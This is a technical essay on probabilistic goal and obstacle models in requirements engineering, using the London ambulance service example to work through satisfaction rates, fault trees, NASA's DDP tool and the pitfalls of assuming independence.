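The figures for full automation also hold only if it makes no more errors than the paper system. In the first calculation, 1% of ambulances recorded as available are unavailable, 2% of available ambulances are recorded as unavailable, and 1% of mobilisations fail. When Letier and van Lamsweerde raised these rates to 5%, 10% and 10%, the 8-minute rate fell to 45% and the 14-minute rate to 90%. Both are below the results for automated allocation alone at the original error rates. A service choosing between the two designs would therefore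 need to know whether automated mobilisation leads to more errors. Because all three error rates rose together, the calculation does not show which increase lowered the response rates most.

Letier and van Lamsweerde call the inputs "plausible (but fictitious)" and say that the results are for comparing designs, not for forecasting. A ranking of designs is useful, but it can't show whether a design meets a percentage target. Automated allocation misses the 14-minute target by 2 points and full automation just reaches it, so a small error in the model could change which designs comply. The paper's own figures suggest the likely size of such errors. The current rates listed with the objective functions are 35% and 80%, while the model of the paper-based system gives 30% and 84%. If the listed rates are measurements, the model is wrong by 4 or 5 points even for the existing system.

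### Working back from the target

An analyst can also use the equations from the top down, by fixing the target, keeping the estimates for most of the leaf variables and solving for the rest. In the fully automated system, for instance, the target rates determine how often the records of ambulance availability may be wrong. Such a limit becomes a requirement if the software is responsible for the leaf goal, and otherwise an assumption that somebody should check.

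In the example above, 97% of incidents in which nothing goes wrong get an ambulance within 14 minutes. To reach 95% of all incidents in time, the three failures can affect no more than 1 − 0.95/0.97 = 2.1% of them. Rates of at most 0.7% each would meet this limit, as would rates of 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.2%. Because the target limits the three rates only jointly, somebody still has to decide which component should improve most, presumably by comparing the cost of each improvement.

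### Searching through many designs

In 2004 Letier and van Lamsweerde solved the integrals with Mathematica, a general mathematics program, and adapted the calculation to each model. This is manageable for three designs but not for hundreds. Heaven and Letier automated the evaluation by simulation in *Simulating and optimising design decisions in quantitative goal models* (2011). In such a simulation, a program draws a random value for each leaf variable, puts the values into the equations and records the response time, then repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated calls within 14 minutes is an estimate of the 14-minute rate. With 10,000 simulated calls and a true rate of 95%, the typical sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points. Simulation also makes shared variables easier to handle, because the program can draw each one once per call and use it wherever it appears.

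Heaven and Letier combined simulation with a search for good designs. According to Busari (2019), *Modelling and Analysing Software Requirements and Architecture Decisions under Uncertainty*, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better designs found so far. They applied it to the London model with three objectives: a high 8-minute rate, a high 14-minute rate and a low cost. The search produces a set of Pareto-optimal designs, meaning that any design that does better than one of them on one objective does worse on another. Decision-makers then choose among these designs without having to fix in advance how much money one percentage point of either rate is worth.

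### What is it worth to know more?

A simulation can give precise results from wrong inputs. If nobody knows how reliably crews will use a new data terminal, the service might pay for a trial before choosing a design. *Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture* (Letier, Stefan and Barr, 2014) presents a way to calculate whether such a trial would be worthwhile, using the example of a system for coordinating emergency response teams.

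The analyst first describes the uncertainty about each design's effects as probability distributions, simulates the consequences and shortlists designs by expected cost, benefit and risk. Some decisions are then closed, because every design on the shortlist makes the same choice. For the decisions that remain open, the analyst calculates the expected value of perfect information:

(average, over all simulations, of the best design's net benefit in each) − (highest average net benefit of any single design)

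Suppose automated mobilisation would bring a net benefit of £800,000 if crews use the terminals reliably and a loss of £400,000 if they do not. The two outcomes are equally likely, and radio brings £300,000 either way. Without more information, radio is the better choice, since automation brings only £200,000 on average. A service that knew the outcome in advance would choose automation in the good case and radio in the bad one, for an average of £550,000. Perfect information is therefore worth £250,000, and a trial that costs more than this is not worth running. A similar calculation for one input at a time shows which estimate is most worth researching further.

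Busari and Letier later built both kinds of analysis into a tool called RADAR. In *Scalability Analysis of the RADAR Decision Support Tool* (2017), they report that it took 111 seconds to analyse 6,912 designs for an emergency response system. This version simulated every possible design, and each new decision multiplies the number of designs. Ten independent decisions with three options each give 59,049 designs, roughly the limit of what they considered practical. In a thesis, Busari therefore added search algorithms that simulate only some of the designs.

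### The work of building the equations

Even with faster computers, the analyst still has to write the equations. In the 2004 ambulance model, the top goal, its two subgoals and one countermeasure have a total of ten quality variables, each of which needs a definition and either an equation or an estimate. Letier and van Lamsweerde began a catalogue of reusable equations, such as one for a goal that the system reaches in two stages, where the delays add up and either stage can fail. Such a catalogue would not supply the formula for the distance to the nearest ambulance, which somebody had to derive for this problem. Busari concludes in a review of the field that quantitative goal models are more accurate than qualitative ones but take more effort to build.

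Hand-made equations can also be wrong. An example is Busari's RADAR version of the ambulance model, which covers 648 designs. All five shortlisted designs keep paper-based allocation and radio, and Busari concludes that paper outperforms automated allocation in this model. But according to the model's equations, fully automated allocation should never be the worse choice, because it takes 5 seconds on average instead of 60 and the model includes no cost for it.

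The reported 12 to 13% risk of exceeding 14 minutes does not fit the inputs either. Dividing the average distance by the average speed gives a drive of about 18 minutes, so most ambulances should be late. The reported figures are closer to the chance of arriving within 14 minutes. If the tool was minimising that chance by mistake, it would have selected slow designs, which would explain the shortlist.

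In the same model, further information about any input has a value of zero. The model's revenue is the same however quickly ambulances arrive, so better knowledge of response times could never change which design has the highest net benefit. The zero value therefore doesn't mean that the estimates are good enough.

Anyone who reads the equations can find these errors, because the variables stand for times, distances and money. But someone has to check, because a tool that simulates hundreds of designs in seconds will produce a shortlist even if the model is faulty.

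## How is a goal's probability computed from its obstacles?

Letier and van Lamsweerde's method needs new variables and equations for every refinement. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis* (2012), Cailliau and van Lamsweerde proposed a simpler calculation in which each goal and each obstacle has a single probability. The analyst estimates how often the leaf obstacles occur, then uses a few standard rules to calculate the probabilities of the leaf goals and the goals above them. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde kept these rules in their longer 2013 paper. The simpler method loses some detail. For example, a goal's probability shows how often ambulances miss a time limit, but not by how much.

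### What the probabilities measure

For a goal with condition C and target T, the probability of satisfaction is

P(G) = (number of possible behaviours that meet both C and T) / (number of possible behaviours that meet C)

For example, if the service allocates an ambulance in 4 possible behaviours and mobilises it in 3 of them, the mobilisation goal has a probability of 0.75.

The calculation leaves out behaviours in which C never holds, because they satisfy the goal trivially. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and the service allocates an ambulance in only 4 of them. If the other 96 counted as successes, one failed mobilisation would give a success rate of 99% instead of 75%.

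A count of behaviours matches a real frequency only if all the behaviours are equally likely. Cailliau replaced the counting definition in the 2018 thesis. The worked examples of 2012 and 2013 avoid the problem because they use shares of cases, such as the share of mobilised ambulances that get stuck in traffic.

Each goal can have two rates. The required satisfaction rate, RSR(G), comes from a standard, a regulation or the stakeholders. The computed satisfaction rate is the P(G) that follows from the model. The difference between them is the violation severity:

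SV(G) = RSR(G) − P(G)

A positive value means the goal misses its target, and a negative value is a safety margin. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* (2020) applies the same two rates to cloud computing.

Violation severity is only the difference between the required rate and the rate reached. A goal that requires 95% and reaches 93% has a severity of 2 percentage points and fails 1.4 times as often as allowed. A goal that requires 99.9% and reaches 97.9% has the same severity but fails 21 times as often as allowed. An analyst who compares different goals therefore needs to look at the required rates as well. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also suggest weighting each severity by the priority of its goal.

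The formal definition of an obstacle's probability divides by all possible behaviours, not only those that meet the goal's condition. Suppose the service mobilises an ambulance in half of all behaviours, and 2% of mobilised ambulances get stuck in traffic. The formal definition gives the traffic jam a probability of 1%, which would make the driving goal look safer than it is. The worked example avoids this problem by stating every estimate as a share of mobilised ambulances, and analysts should do the same.

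### From leaf obstacles to a late ambulance

The worked example uses the obstacle tree for the 11-minute drive, in which an ambulance can be late because it gets lost, gets stuck in traffic or breaks down. The inputs are hypothetical.

Getting lost takes both an unfamiliar area and a broken GPS. For an obstacle O that needs all of its sub-obstacles SO₁, SO₂ and so on, the rule is

P(O) = P(SO₁) × P(SO₂) × … × P(O | SO₁, SO₂, …)

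The last factor is the chance that O occurs once all the sub-obstacles have occurred. In the example, 20% of mobilised ambulances go to unfamiliar areas, 10% have no working GPS, and 95% of the crews with both problems get lost:

P(lost) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

Where any one of several sub-obstacles can cause the parent, the rule is

P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(SO₁) × P(O | SO₁)) × (1 − P(SO₂) × P(O | SO₂)) × …

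Each bracket is the chance that one sub-obstacle does not cause the parent. Their product is the chance that none of them does. In the example, 2% of mobilised ambulances get stuck in traffic and 0.5% break down. Of the lost ambulances 99% arrive late, as do 98% of those stuck in traffic and all of those that break down. Getting lost therefore makes 0.019 × 0.99 = 1.881% of ambulances late, traffic jams 1.96% and breakdowns 0.5%, so

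P(late) = 1 − 0.98119 × 0.9804 × 0.995 = 0.0429

Adding the three causes would give 4.34% instead of 4.29%, because an ambulance that was both lost and stuck would count twice. The difference is small here because the obstacles are rare. With three obstacles that each cause failure in 40% of cases, the sum would be an impossible 120%, while the rule gives 78%. Both rules assume that the sub-obstacles occur independently.

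The conditional factors should measure how often an obstacle causes its parent, not how often the two occur together. The 2013 definitions are too loose, since they require only that the goal have some chance of failing when the obstacle occurs. Ambulances are sometimes late on Tuesdays, so "it is Tuesday" would qualify as an obstacle. If an analyst added it as a fourth cause, with a probability of one in seven and the usual 4.3% chance of lateness, the computed share of late ambulances would rise to 4.9% even though no more ambulances were late. Cailliau's thesis tightens the definition by requiring that an obstacle make the goal's failure more likely than it otherwise is.

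The next rule leads from the root obstacle RO to the leaf goal LG:

P(LG) = 1 − P(RO) × P(¬LG | RO)

In the example, the root obstacle is simply the negation of the goal, so the last factor is 1 and the goal has a probability of 1 − 0.0429 = 0.957. If a leaf goal has several separate obstacles, the analyst works out the chance of escaping each one and multiplies the results:

P(LG) = (1 − P(O₁) × P(¬LG | O₁)) × (1 − P(O₂) × P(¬LG | O₂)) × …

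### From leaf goals to the top goal

A parent goal G with two subgoals can succeed because both subgoals hold, or because one of them holds and happens to be enough. The general rule adds up these possibilities:

P(G) = P(SG₁, SG₂) + P(SG₁, ¬SG₂) × P(G | SG₁, ¬SG₂) + P(¬SG₁, SG₂) × P(G | ¬SG₁, SG₂)

This version assumes that the parent always succeeds when both subgoals hold and always fails when neither does.

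We need the general rule for the fax and phone goals. The fax order reaches the crew in 90% of cases and the phone order in 95%. Either order is enough, so both conditional factors are 1. The crew at the station therefore gets an order unless both channels fail.

In a milestone refinement, the system has to reach one subgoal on the way to the next, as when the service must mobilise an ambulance before it can drive to the scene. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde take it that neither subgoal is enough alone, which leaves a product:

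P(G) = P(SG₁) × P(SG₂)

In a case-based refinement, each subgoal covers one situation. An allocated ambulance is either at its station or on the road, and the rule weights each subgoal by how often its situation, the case condition CS, arises:

P(G) = P(CS) × P(SG₁) + (1 − P(CS)) × P(SG₂)

Of the six standard refinement patterns in the 2013 paper, five use a product and only the case-based pattern uses a weighted sum.

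The remaining inputs are that allocation succeeds in 98% of cases, that mobilisation on the road also succeeds in 98%, and that 60% of allocated ambulances are at their stations. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Goal | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise an ambulance that is at its station | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Mobilise an allocated ambulance within 2 minutes | 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.98 | 0.989 |
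| Be on the scene within 13 minutes of allocation | 0.989 × 0.9571 | 0.947 |
| Be on the scene within 14 minutes of the report | 0.98 × 0.947 | 0.928 |

Both papers print 0.984 for the second row, but their own inputs give 0.989, and only 0.989 leads to their final result of 92.8%.

The standard requires 95%, so the violation severity is 2.2 percentage points. Out of 10,000 reported incidents, the service fails to allocate an ambulance in time for 200, fails to mobilise one in time for another 108, and sends one that arrives late to another 415. These 723 failures exceed the 500 that the standard allows. Even perfect allocation would raise the top goal only to 94.7%, so the service also has to improve mobilisation or travel times.

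The result is probably too pessimistic, because the product rule counts a failure whenever one stage exceeds its time limit, even if another stage makes up the delay. If another stage made up the delay in about three in ten of the 723 failures, the service would meet the standard.

An analyst can correct for this with the general rule by estimating how often an ambulance arrives in time even though one stage ran over its limit. Letier and van Lamsweerde's method doesn't need this estimate because it adds up the stage times.

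### Which obstacles matter together

When the top goal misses its target, the analyst needs to find out which obstacles to work on. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call a combination of obstacles critical for a goal if it gives the goal a positive violation severity. For the ambulance model, they vary the three causes of a late drive but keep allocation and mobilisation at the rates computed above. They treat the unfamiliar area and the broken GPS as one obstacle, "lost". The results in the table are recalculated from the inputs and differ from the printed figures by at most 0.03 points.

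| Obstacles that can occur on the drive | Top goal | Violation severity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.92% | −1.92 |
| Breakdown | 96.44% | −1.44 |
| Lost | 95.10% | −0.10 |
| Traffic jam | 95.02% | −0.02 |
| Lost, breakdown | 94.62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic jam, breakdown | 94.55% | 0.45 |
| Lost, traffic jam | 93.23% | 1.77 |
| All three | 92.77% | 2.23 |

No single obstacle lowers the goal's probability below 95%, but any two together do. The worst pair is getting lost and getting stuck in traffic, so Cailliau and van Lamsweerde recommend dealing with that pair first. Eliminating just one of the three obstacles is never enough. Without traffic jams, for example, the service would still reach only 94.62% of incidents in time.

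The clean division between single obstacles and pairs depends on very small differences. Traffic jams alone leave a margin of 0.02 points, so they would be critical on their own if 2.03% of ambulances got stuck instead of 2%. Few services could measure the rate that precisely. The ranking of the pairs is more robust, since the worst pair has about four times the violation severity of the next.

The results also depend on the rest of the model. Even with no obstacles on the drive, failures in allocation and mobilisation make the service miss 3.08% of incidents, more than half of the 5% that the standard allows. If allocation and mobilisation never failed, the top goal would reach 95.7% even with all three obstacles on the drive.

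A critical combination differs from an obstruction set, which is a smallest combination of leaf obstacles that makes a goal fail on a particular occasion. A traffic jam alone can be an obstruction set, because it is enough to delay one ambulance. It is not a critical combination in this example because jams are too rare to bring the overall rate below 95%.

Trying every combination takes too long when there are many obstacles. Ten obstacles have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore look for the most damaging combination of each size, so that an analyst can see how much each additional obstacle adds to the violation severity. They calculated every combination for the example, but note that faster algorithms exist for this kind of search.

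A quicker check is to let one leaf goal fail at its computed rate while all the others always succeed. This is called local impact analysis, whereas global impact analysis lets all the leaf goals fail at once. In the ambulance model, the top goal is satisfied 95.7% of the time if only the drive can fail and 98% if only allocation can fail, so neither alone violates the standard.

This check can miss problems with backups. If the phone always works, the failure of one fax in ten has no effect on the top goal, and the same is true of phone failures if the fax always works. An analyst who checked only one goal at a time would conclude that neither channel mattered, although the service fails to mobilise a crew at its station whenever both are down.

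### What does the goal model add to a fault tree?

A fault tree starts from a failure of the whole system, called the top event, and traces it down through AND and OR gates to basic events such as a broken sensor. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the standard formulas for independent events, which Letier and van Lamsweerde also use for yes/no variables. The obstacle rules reduce to these formulas when each sub-obstacle, or each combination of sub-obstacles that an AND-refinement requires, is certain to cause its parent obstacle.

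Linking obstacles to goals doesn't change the arithmetic, so an analyst could draw a fault tree for "no ambulance on the scene within 14 minutes", give it the same inputs and get the same 7.2% failure rate. The conditional factors would become extra basic events, such as "the crew cannot find its way without the GPS".

A goal model helps the analyst decide what to put in the tree. Every root obstacle is the negation of a leaf goal, so a list of leaf goals is also a list of failures to investigate. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde argue that without a goal model it can be hard to find the right starting points. This is a fair point, but according to Cailliau's thesis, engineers who use fault trees often take top events from event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial accident, or from systematic hazard reviews.

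The goal model also gives the analyst a rate for every goal between the leaf obstacles and the top, and any of these goals can have its own target. Fault-tree analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that produce the top event, which closely resemble obstruction sets. Cailliau points out that a fault-tree analysis stops at the top event, while obstacle analysis continues up through the goals. For the ambulance service, the same estimates give a failure rate of 4.3% for the drive, 5.3% from allocation onwards and 7.2% from the first report.

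Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also make the stronger claim that the links in a fault tree have "no precise semantics" and that its nodes are only event names. The claim about links is wrong for standard fault trees. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*, give the usual definition, called the structure function. It assigns each basic event the value 1 if it has occurred and 0 if not. An AND gate has the value 1 if all its inputs do, and an OR gate if at least one does. These rules determine whether the top event occurs for any combination of basic events.

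Nicoletti and colleagues also define a logic for querying fault trees, including whether the probability of one event, given another, stays below a stated limit. An analyst could use it to check whether ambulances are late in at most 5% of cases. The analyst doesn't need a goal model to check a percentage target like this, but has to get the target from somewhere else.

The complaint about event names is more convincing. The structure function shows what follows from a tree, but not whether the tree is correct. If an engineer puts "GPS not working" directly under "ambulance late", the function will count every GPS failure as a late arrival. In a goal model with formal definitions, an analyst can test whether the first condition, together with the known domain properties, implies the second. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because many teams write their goals in plain English and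 a probabilistic link can be valid without strict implication.

Fault trees also have better-developed tools for equipment that breaks and gets repaired. Suppose a device fails at a constant rate λ, nobody notices until the next inspection, and inspections take place at intervals of τ. If repairs are quick, Jahanian gives the average share of time for which the device is out of order as

q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

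For a GPS unit that fails once in five years on average, yearly inspections give q = 9.4%, close to the 10% in the ambulance example. Inspections every six months would reduce it to 4.8%. The 10% is an input to the obstacle model, which has no parameter for the inspection interval, but an analyst can calculate the probability this way and enter it for a leaf obstacle.

### What does it add to NASA's risk tool?

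Cailliau and van Lamsweerde say their technique builds on Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP), a method and software tool from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Cornford, Dunphy and Feather explain DDP in *Optimizing the Design of Spacecraft Systems using risk as currency* (2002). Early in a project, experts meet for half-day sessions and list the requirements, the failure modes (things that could prevent the requirements from being met) and the possible countermeasures. They give each requirement a weight and each failure mode a likelihood. They then estimate how much of each requirement each failure mode would destroy, and how effective each countermeasure would be against each failure mode.

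The risk from a failure mode is its likelihood multiplied by the weighted sum of its impacts:

risk = likelihood × Σ (weight of requirement × share of requirement lost)

Suppose arriving on time has a weight of 10 and avoiding unplanned repairs has a weight of 5. A traffic jam with probability 0.02 causes a 98% loss of the first requirement and no loss of the second, so its risk is 0.02 × 9.8 = 0.196. A breakdown with probability 0.005 causes a total loss of both, so its risk is 0.005 × 15 = 0.075. Each countermeasure multiplies the risk by the fraction of cases it doesn't prevent. If better maintenance prevents half of all breakdowns and a warning light prevents 60% of the rest, the remaining risk is 0.075 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.015.

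These scores help compare failure modes and decide where to spend money, but a risk of 0.196 is not the share of ambulances that arrive late, so it cannot be compared with a 95% target. The score also depends on the weights. If the service raised the weight of avoiding repairs from 5 to 40, breakdowns would score 0.25 and rank above traffic jams, even though both happened as often as before. Cornford and colleagues acknowledge that changing the relative weights can significantly alter the balance of risks. In the obstacle framework, priorities affect how goals are compared but not the computed rate of any goal.

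DDP also has less structure. According to Cailliau, its requirement trees group related items like folders and don't specify that some requirements together guarantee another. Its failure modes form trees of alternatives, with no equivalent of an AND-refinement. When several failure modes affect one requirement, the tool adds their impacts and caps the total at 1.

This makes backups hard to represent. If experts list "fax fails" and "phone fails" as two failure modes, the tool adds their effects, but the service fails to reach a crew at its station only when both occur. The experts can instead list "fax and phone both fail" as a single failure mode, but then they have to estimate its likelihood directly rather than calculate it from the two separate rates. They also have to consider every pairing of a failure mode with a requirement. Fifty of each make 2,500 pairings, though many will have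 no impact. In a goal model, the analyst estimates an obstacle's effect only on the item directly above it, and the rules calculate the effects further up the model.

DDP is nevertheless better suited to some early decisions. It can handle requirements with no clear test of success, and it tracks how much money, mass and electrical power each countermeasure uses. *Quantitative risk-based requirements reasoning*, a later account from NASA, reports that DDP identified the requirements that would be hardest to attain and helped teams allocate resources, though this is the developers' own assessment. Cornford and colleagues suggest using DDP first, to find the risks that are large or uncertain enough to deserve a more detailed probabilistic calculation. A project could follow this advice by building goal and obstacle models only for requirements that have both a serious risk and a percentage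 target.

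## When is it wrong to multiply the probabilities?

In the ambulance example, the last step multiplies the rate for allocation, 0.98, by the rate for everything after it, 0.947. The result is correct only if failures in the two stages are unrelated and exceeding one stage's time limit always makes the ambulance late. The calculation also depends on whether a rate is an average over all calls or the rate in the worst conditions, because averages and minimums follow different rules.

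### Subgoals with a common cause of failure

Two goals are statistically independent if knowing whether one holds does not change the probability of the other. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013) argue that subgoals are independent whenever their refinement is complete, consistent, and free of superfluous subgoals.

They start their proof by supposing that two subgoals are dependent, which they define to mean that whenever the first holds, the second always holds or always fails. If the second always holds, the first is enough for the parent goal and the second is unnecessary. If the second always fails, the two contradict each other. Either way, the refinement breaks one of the conditions.

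This definition of dependence covers only the two extremes, where one subgoal implies or excludes the other. For example, the second subgoal might hold in 99% of the cases where the first holds and in 50% of the others. The subgoals are then statistically dependent, but the refinement can still meet all three conditions because neither subgoal implies or excludes the other.

Suppose a parent goal needs two subgoals and each fails in 10% of cases. Multiplying their 90% success rates gives 81% for the parent, which is right only if the failures are independent. The parent holds in 80% of cases if the failures never coincide and in 90% if they always do. With five such subgoals, the product is 59%, but the parent's rate can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

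In the 2018 thesis, Cailliau calls independence "a difficult condition to guarantee" and gives a counterexample from a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel. To add water to the pool, a pump motor has to start and a valve has to open, and both need electricity. If the power is out 4% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, each subgoal is satisfied 96% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives about 92%. But the motor and the valve fail during the same outages, so the pool actually gets its water 96% of the time.

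Here multiplication makes the system look worse than it is. When a system has backups, multiplying can make it look better than it is, and the error can be much larger. An example is the mine design in which the pump and its backup alarm relied on the same water sensor. Letier and van Lamsweerde call the effect on the goal of keeping miners out of a flooded mine "disastrous".

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a sensor misses high water once in 1,000 times, and the pump and the alarm each fail for other reasons once in 100 times. If each has its own sensor, both fail about once in 8,300 times. If they share a sensor, both fail about once in 900 times.

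The fax and phone orders in the ambulance model could have the same weakness. The fax fails in 10% of cases and the phone in 5%, so both fail in 0.5% of cases if the failures are independent. If the phone fails only when the fax also fails, perhaps because they share a line, both fail in 5% of cases. The rate for the top goal then falls from 92.8% to 90.2%.

### Counting each obstacle once

To deal with shared obstacles, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, changed the order of the calculation. Instead of calculating a rate for every goal on the way up, the analyst first collects the top goal's obstruction sets, which are the smallest combinations of leaf obstacles that make it fail. Only then does the analyst calculate a probability. The sets come from four rules:

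- A leaf obstacle forms a set by itself.
- An obstacle with alternative causes takes the sets of all its causes.
- If an obstacle needs several sub-obstacles at once, each of its sets combines one set from every sub-obstacle.
- A goal takes the sets of all its subgoals.

Cailliau's full model of the pump motor has six leaf obstacles. The motor does not start if the pump has a mechanical fault (14%) or an electrical fault (1%), or if the power cabling (2%) or the backup battery (2%) fails. It also does not start if the main supply (5%) and the diesel generator (1%) are both down. This gives five obstruction sets, four with one obstacle each and one with two, and a satisfaction rate of 81.7%.

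In the simpler example with the motor and the valve, each subgoal has the single set {no power}. The parent goal takes the sets of both, but they are identical, so it has only one set and its rate is correctly calculated as 96%.

Different obstruction sets can still share an obstacle. Suppose the main supply fails in 10% of cases, and the generator has two independent faults: it may not start, or it may run out of fuel, each with a probability of 50%. The obstruction sets are {supply fails, generator does not start} and {supply fails, generator runs out of fuel}, each with a probability of 5%. Treating the sets as independent gives a failure rate of 9.75%. But both include the same supply failure, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%, where 0.75 is the probability of at least one generator fault.

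A binary decision diagram solves this problem. It is a chart of yes/no questions, one about each obstacle, in a fixed order. Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, which is 1 if the goal fails and 0 if it does not. Each obstacle appears at most once on any path, so the calculation cannot count it twice.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde work through a small example, in which a heat detector should notice a fire in time. The goal has three obstruction sets:

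- The fire is too far from the detector (0.004).
- The detector notices the heat too late (0.009).
- The detector is broken (0.005), and a broken detector does not notice the fire (0.98).

The last figure belongs to an assumption about the world, which is treated like an obstacle in the diagram. The first question in the diagram is whether the detector is broken, but the calculation starts from the last question and works back. In each row, the first product is for the answer "no" and the second is for "yes".

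| Question | Calculation | Probability that the goal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector notice the heat too late? | 0.991 × 0 + 0.009 × 1 | 0.009 |
| Is the fire too far away? | 0.996 × 0.009 + 0.004 × 1 | 0.013 |
| Does the broken detector miss the fire? | 0.02 × 0.013 + 0.98 × 1 | 0.980 |
| Is the detector broken? | 0.995 × 0.013 + 0.005 × 0.980 | 0.0178 |

The goal therefore holds in about 98.2% of cases (1 − 0.0178). No obstacle appears in more than one set here, so the ordinary rules would give the same result.

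Building the diagram takes extra time, but only once. On a randomly generated model with 10,000 goals and 10,000 obstacles, Cailliau's program took 13 seconds with the ordinary rules and 18 seconds with a diagram. Once the diagram existed, recalculating took 5 milliseconds, a large advantage for an analyst who wants to try thousands of estimates.

The fourth collection rule can give wrong results for backups because it treats a goal as failed whenever any of its subgoals fails. For the fax and phone goals, it would treat the failure of either channel as a failure to reach the crew, and give a rate of 85.5% instead of 99.5%. The analyst can avoid this by replacing the two goals with one, "the order reaches the crew", whose obstacle occurs only if both channels fail. Cailliau models the main supply and the generator this way.

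According to Cailliau, the diagrams also do not support conditional factors, such as the 99% chance that a lost ambulance arrives late. The thesis recommends the ordinary rules for a single calculation on a model with such factors and no shared obstacles. However, the fire example suggests a way to include conditional factors. Its diagram has a separate item for the 0.98 chance that a broken detector misses the fire, which is in effect a conditional factor.

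### Causes that nobody has listed

The diagram still multiplies the probabilities of different leaf obstacles, so these have to be statistically independent. The term is confusing because the paper on knowledge uncertainty calls obstruction sets "independent" if they share no obstacles. Two sets can meet that condition even if a storm would make both more likely. Cailliau says that domain experts must check carefully whether the obstacles are statistically independent.

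Multiplying the main supply's 5% failure probability by the generator's 1% gives a joint failure rate of 0.05%. If a flood disables both in 0.5% of cases, the true rate is at least ten times as high. An analyst who thinks of the flood can add it to the model as another obstacle, and the diagram will then count it correctly.

Sometimes two obstacles tend to occur together but the analyst cannot name a common cause. For this situation, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde suggest replacing them with three obstacles: only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. In the ambulance example, 20% of trips go to unfamiliar areas and the GPS fails on 10% of trips. Suppose it fails on 30% of trips to unfamiliar areas but on only 5% of the others. The overall GPS failure rate is still 10%, but the three new obstacles have these probabilities:

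| Obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar area, GPS working | 14% |
| Familiar area, GPS broken | 4% |
| Unfamiliar area, GPS broken | 6% |

If the two problems were independent, they would occur together on 2% of trips. If they occur together on 6% instead, the share of mobilised ambulances that arrive late rises from 4.3% to 8.0%, and the top goal's satisfaction rate falls from 92.8% to 89.2%.

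Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call the three new obstacles independent, but they are mutually exclusive, which is a strong form of dependence. If more than one of them can cause the same parent obstacle, the analyst should add their contributions instead of using the formula for independent causes. The technique is practical only for small groups, because ten dependent obstacles would need 1,023 estimates.

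### Stages that make up for each other's delays

The product rule also understates the probability of success when a fast stage makes up for a slow one, as when allocation takes 2 minutes instead of 1 but the ambulance then takes only 10 minutes to arrive. The refinement guarantees that an ambulance is on time if both stages keep to their limits, but it can also be on time when one stage exceeds its limit. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde justify the product rule by pointing out that one subgoal alone is not sufficient for the parent. This means only that satisfying one subgoal does not guarantee success, whereas the product rule assumes that success is then impossible.

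The share of calls reached on time is therefore at least the share that meet both limits. The gap between the two depends on how the analyst divides the 14 minutes. In the earlier example, where mobilisation takes 2 or 4 minutes and the drive takes 5, 9 or 12, 97% of calls are reached on time.

| Limit for mobilisation | Limit for the drive | Share of calls meeting both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 12 min | 0.7 × 1 = 70% |
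| 3 min | 11 min | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% |
| 4 min | 10 min | 1 × 0.9 = 90% |

The service is the same in every row. If a model needs fixed limits, the analyst can try several divisions and keep the highest result, since each result is a valid lower bound.

Letier and van Lamsweerde avoid the problem by adding the stage times, but their calculation can still be wrong if the times are not independent. If all the 12-minute drives happened on nights when mobilisation took 4 minutes, 10% of calls would take 16 minutes, and the rate would be 90% instead of 97%.

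The product of the subgoals' rates is a minimum for the parent's rate only if the subgoals guarantee the parent. In 2013 Cailliau and van Lamsweerde called a probabilistic refinement complete if the parent had any chance of holding when all its subgoals held. A refinement could meet this definition even if the parent failed in half of those cases, and the product would then be far too high. Cailliau's thesis corrects this by requiring a probability of 1 for a complete refinement and calling a refinement "partial" if the probability is above 0 but below 1.

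### An average or the worst case?

In the calculations so far, a rate is a share of all cases. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, and then Cailliau in the thesis, define it differently. For each state the system can be in, they consider the probability that the goal holds from there. The goal's satisfaction rate is the lowest of these probabilities.

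Cailliau replaces the 2013 paper's count of behaviours with the assumption that a Markov chain describes the system. In such a chain, the system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, if a pump that is on has a 70% chance of switching off at each step, the chance that it stays on for one step and then switches off is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. The analyst does not have to write the chain down.

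In Cailliau's example, the goal is that an alarm sounds within 5 minutes when the water is low. The probabilities that the goal holds from three possible states are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its satisfaction rate is the lowest of these, 0.1. Unlike an average, the lowest value doesn't depend on how often the system is in each state. An obstacle's rate is defined as the highest value, so an obstacle with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a rate of 0.9.

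Cailliau explains in the thesis that this errs on the side of safety, and that before a system is built, it can be very hard to estimate how long it will spend in each state. The paper on runtime monitoring gives the more practical reason that the technique for monitoring obstacles in a running system needs probabilities for individual states.

The new definition also needs no special treatment of cases in which a goal holds trivially, since they cannot raise a minimum.

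However, the official ambulance standard applies to the average, since it requires a timely response to 95% of all calls. Suppose 5% of mobilised ambulances get stuck in traffic during the busiest quarter of calls and 1% at other times, which averages to the 2% used before. With the other inputs unchanged, the service reaches 90.0% of incidents in time in the busy period and 93.7% otherwise. The average is still 92.8%, and this is the rate to compare with the standard, not the lower busy-period rate.

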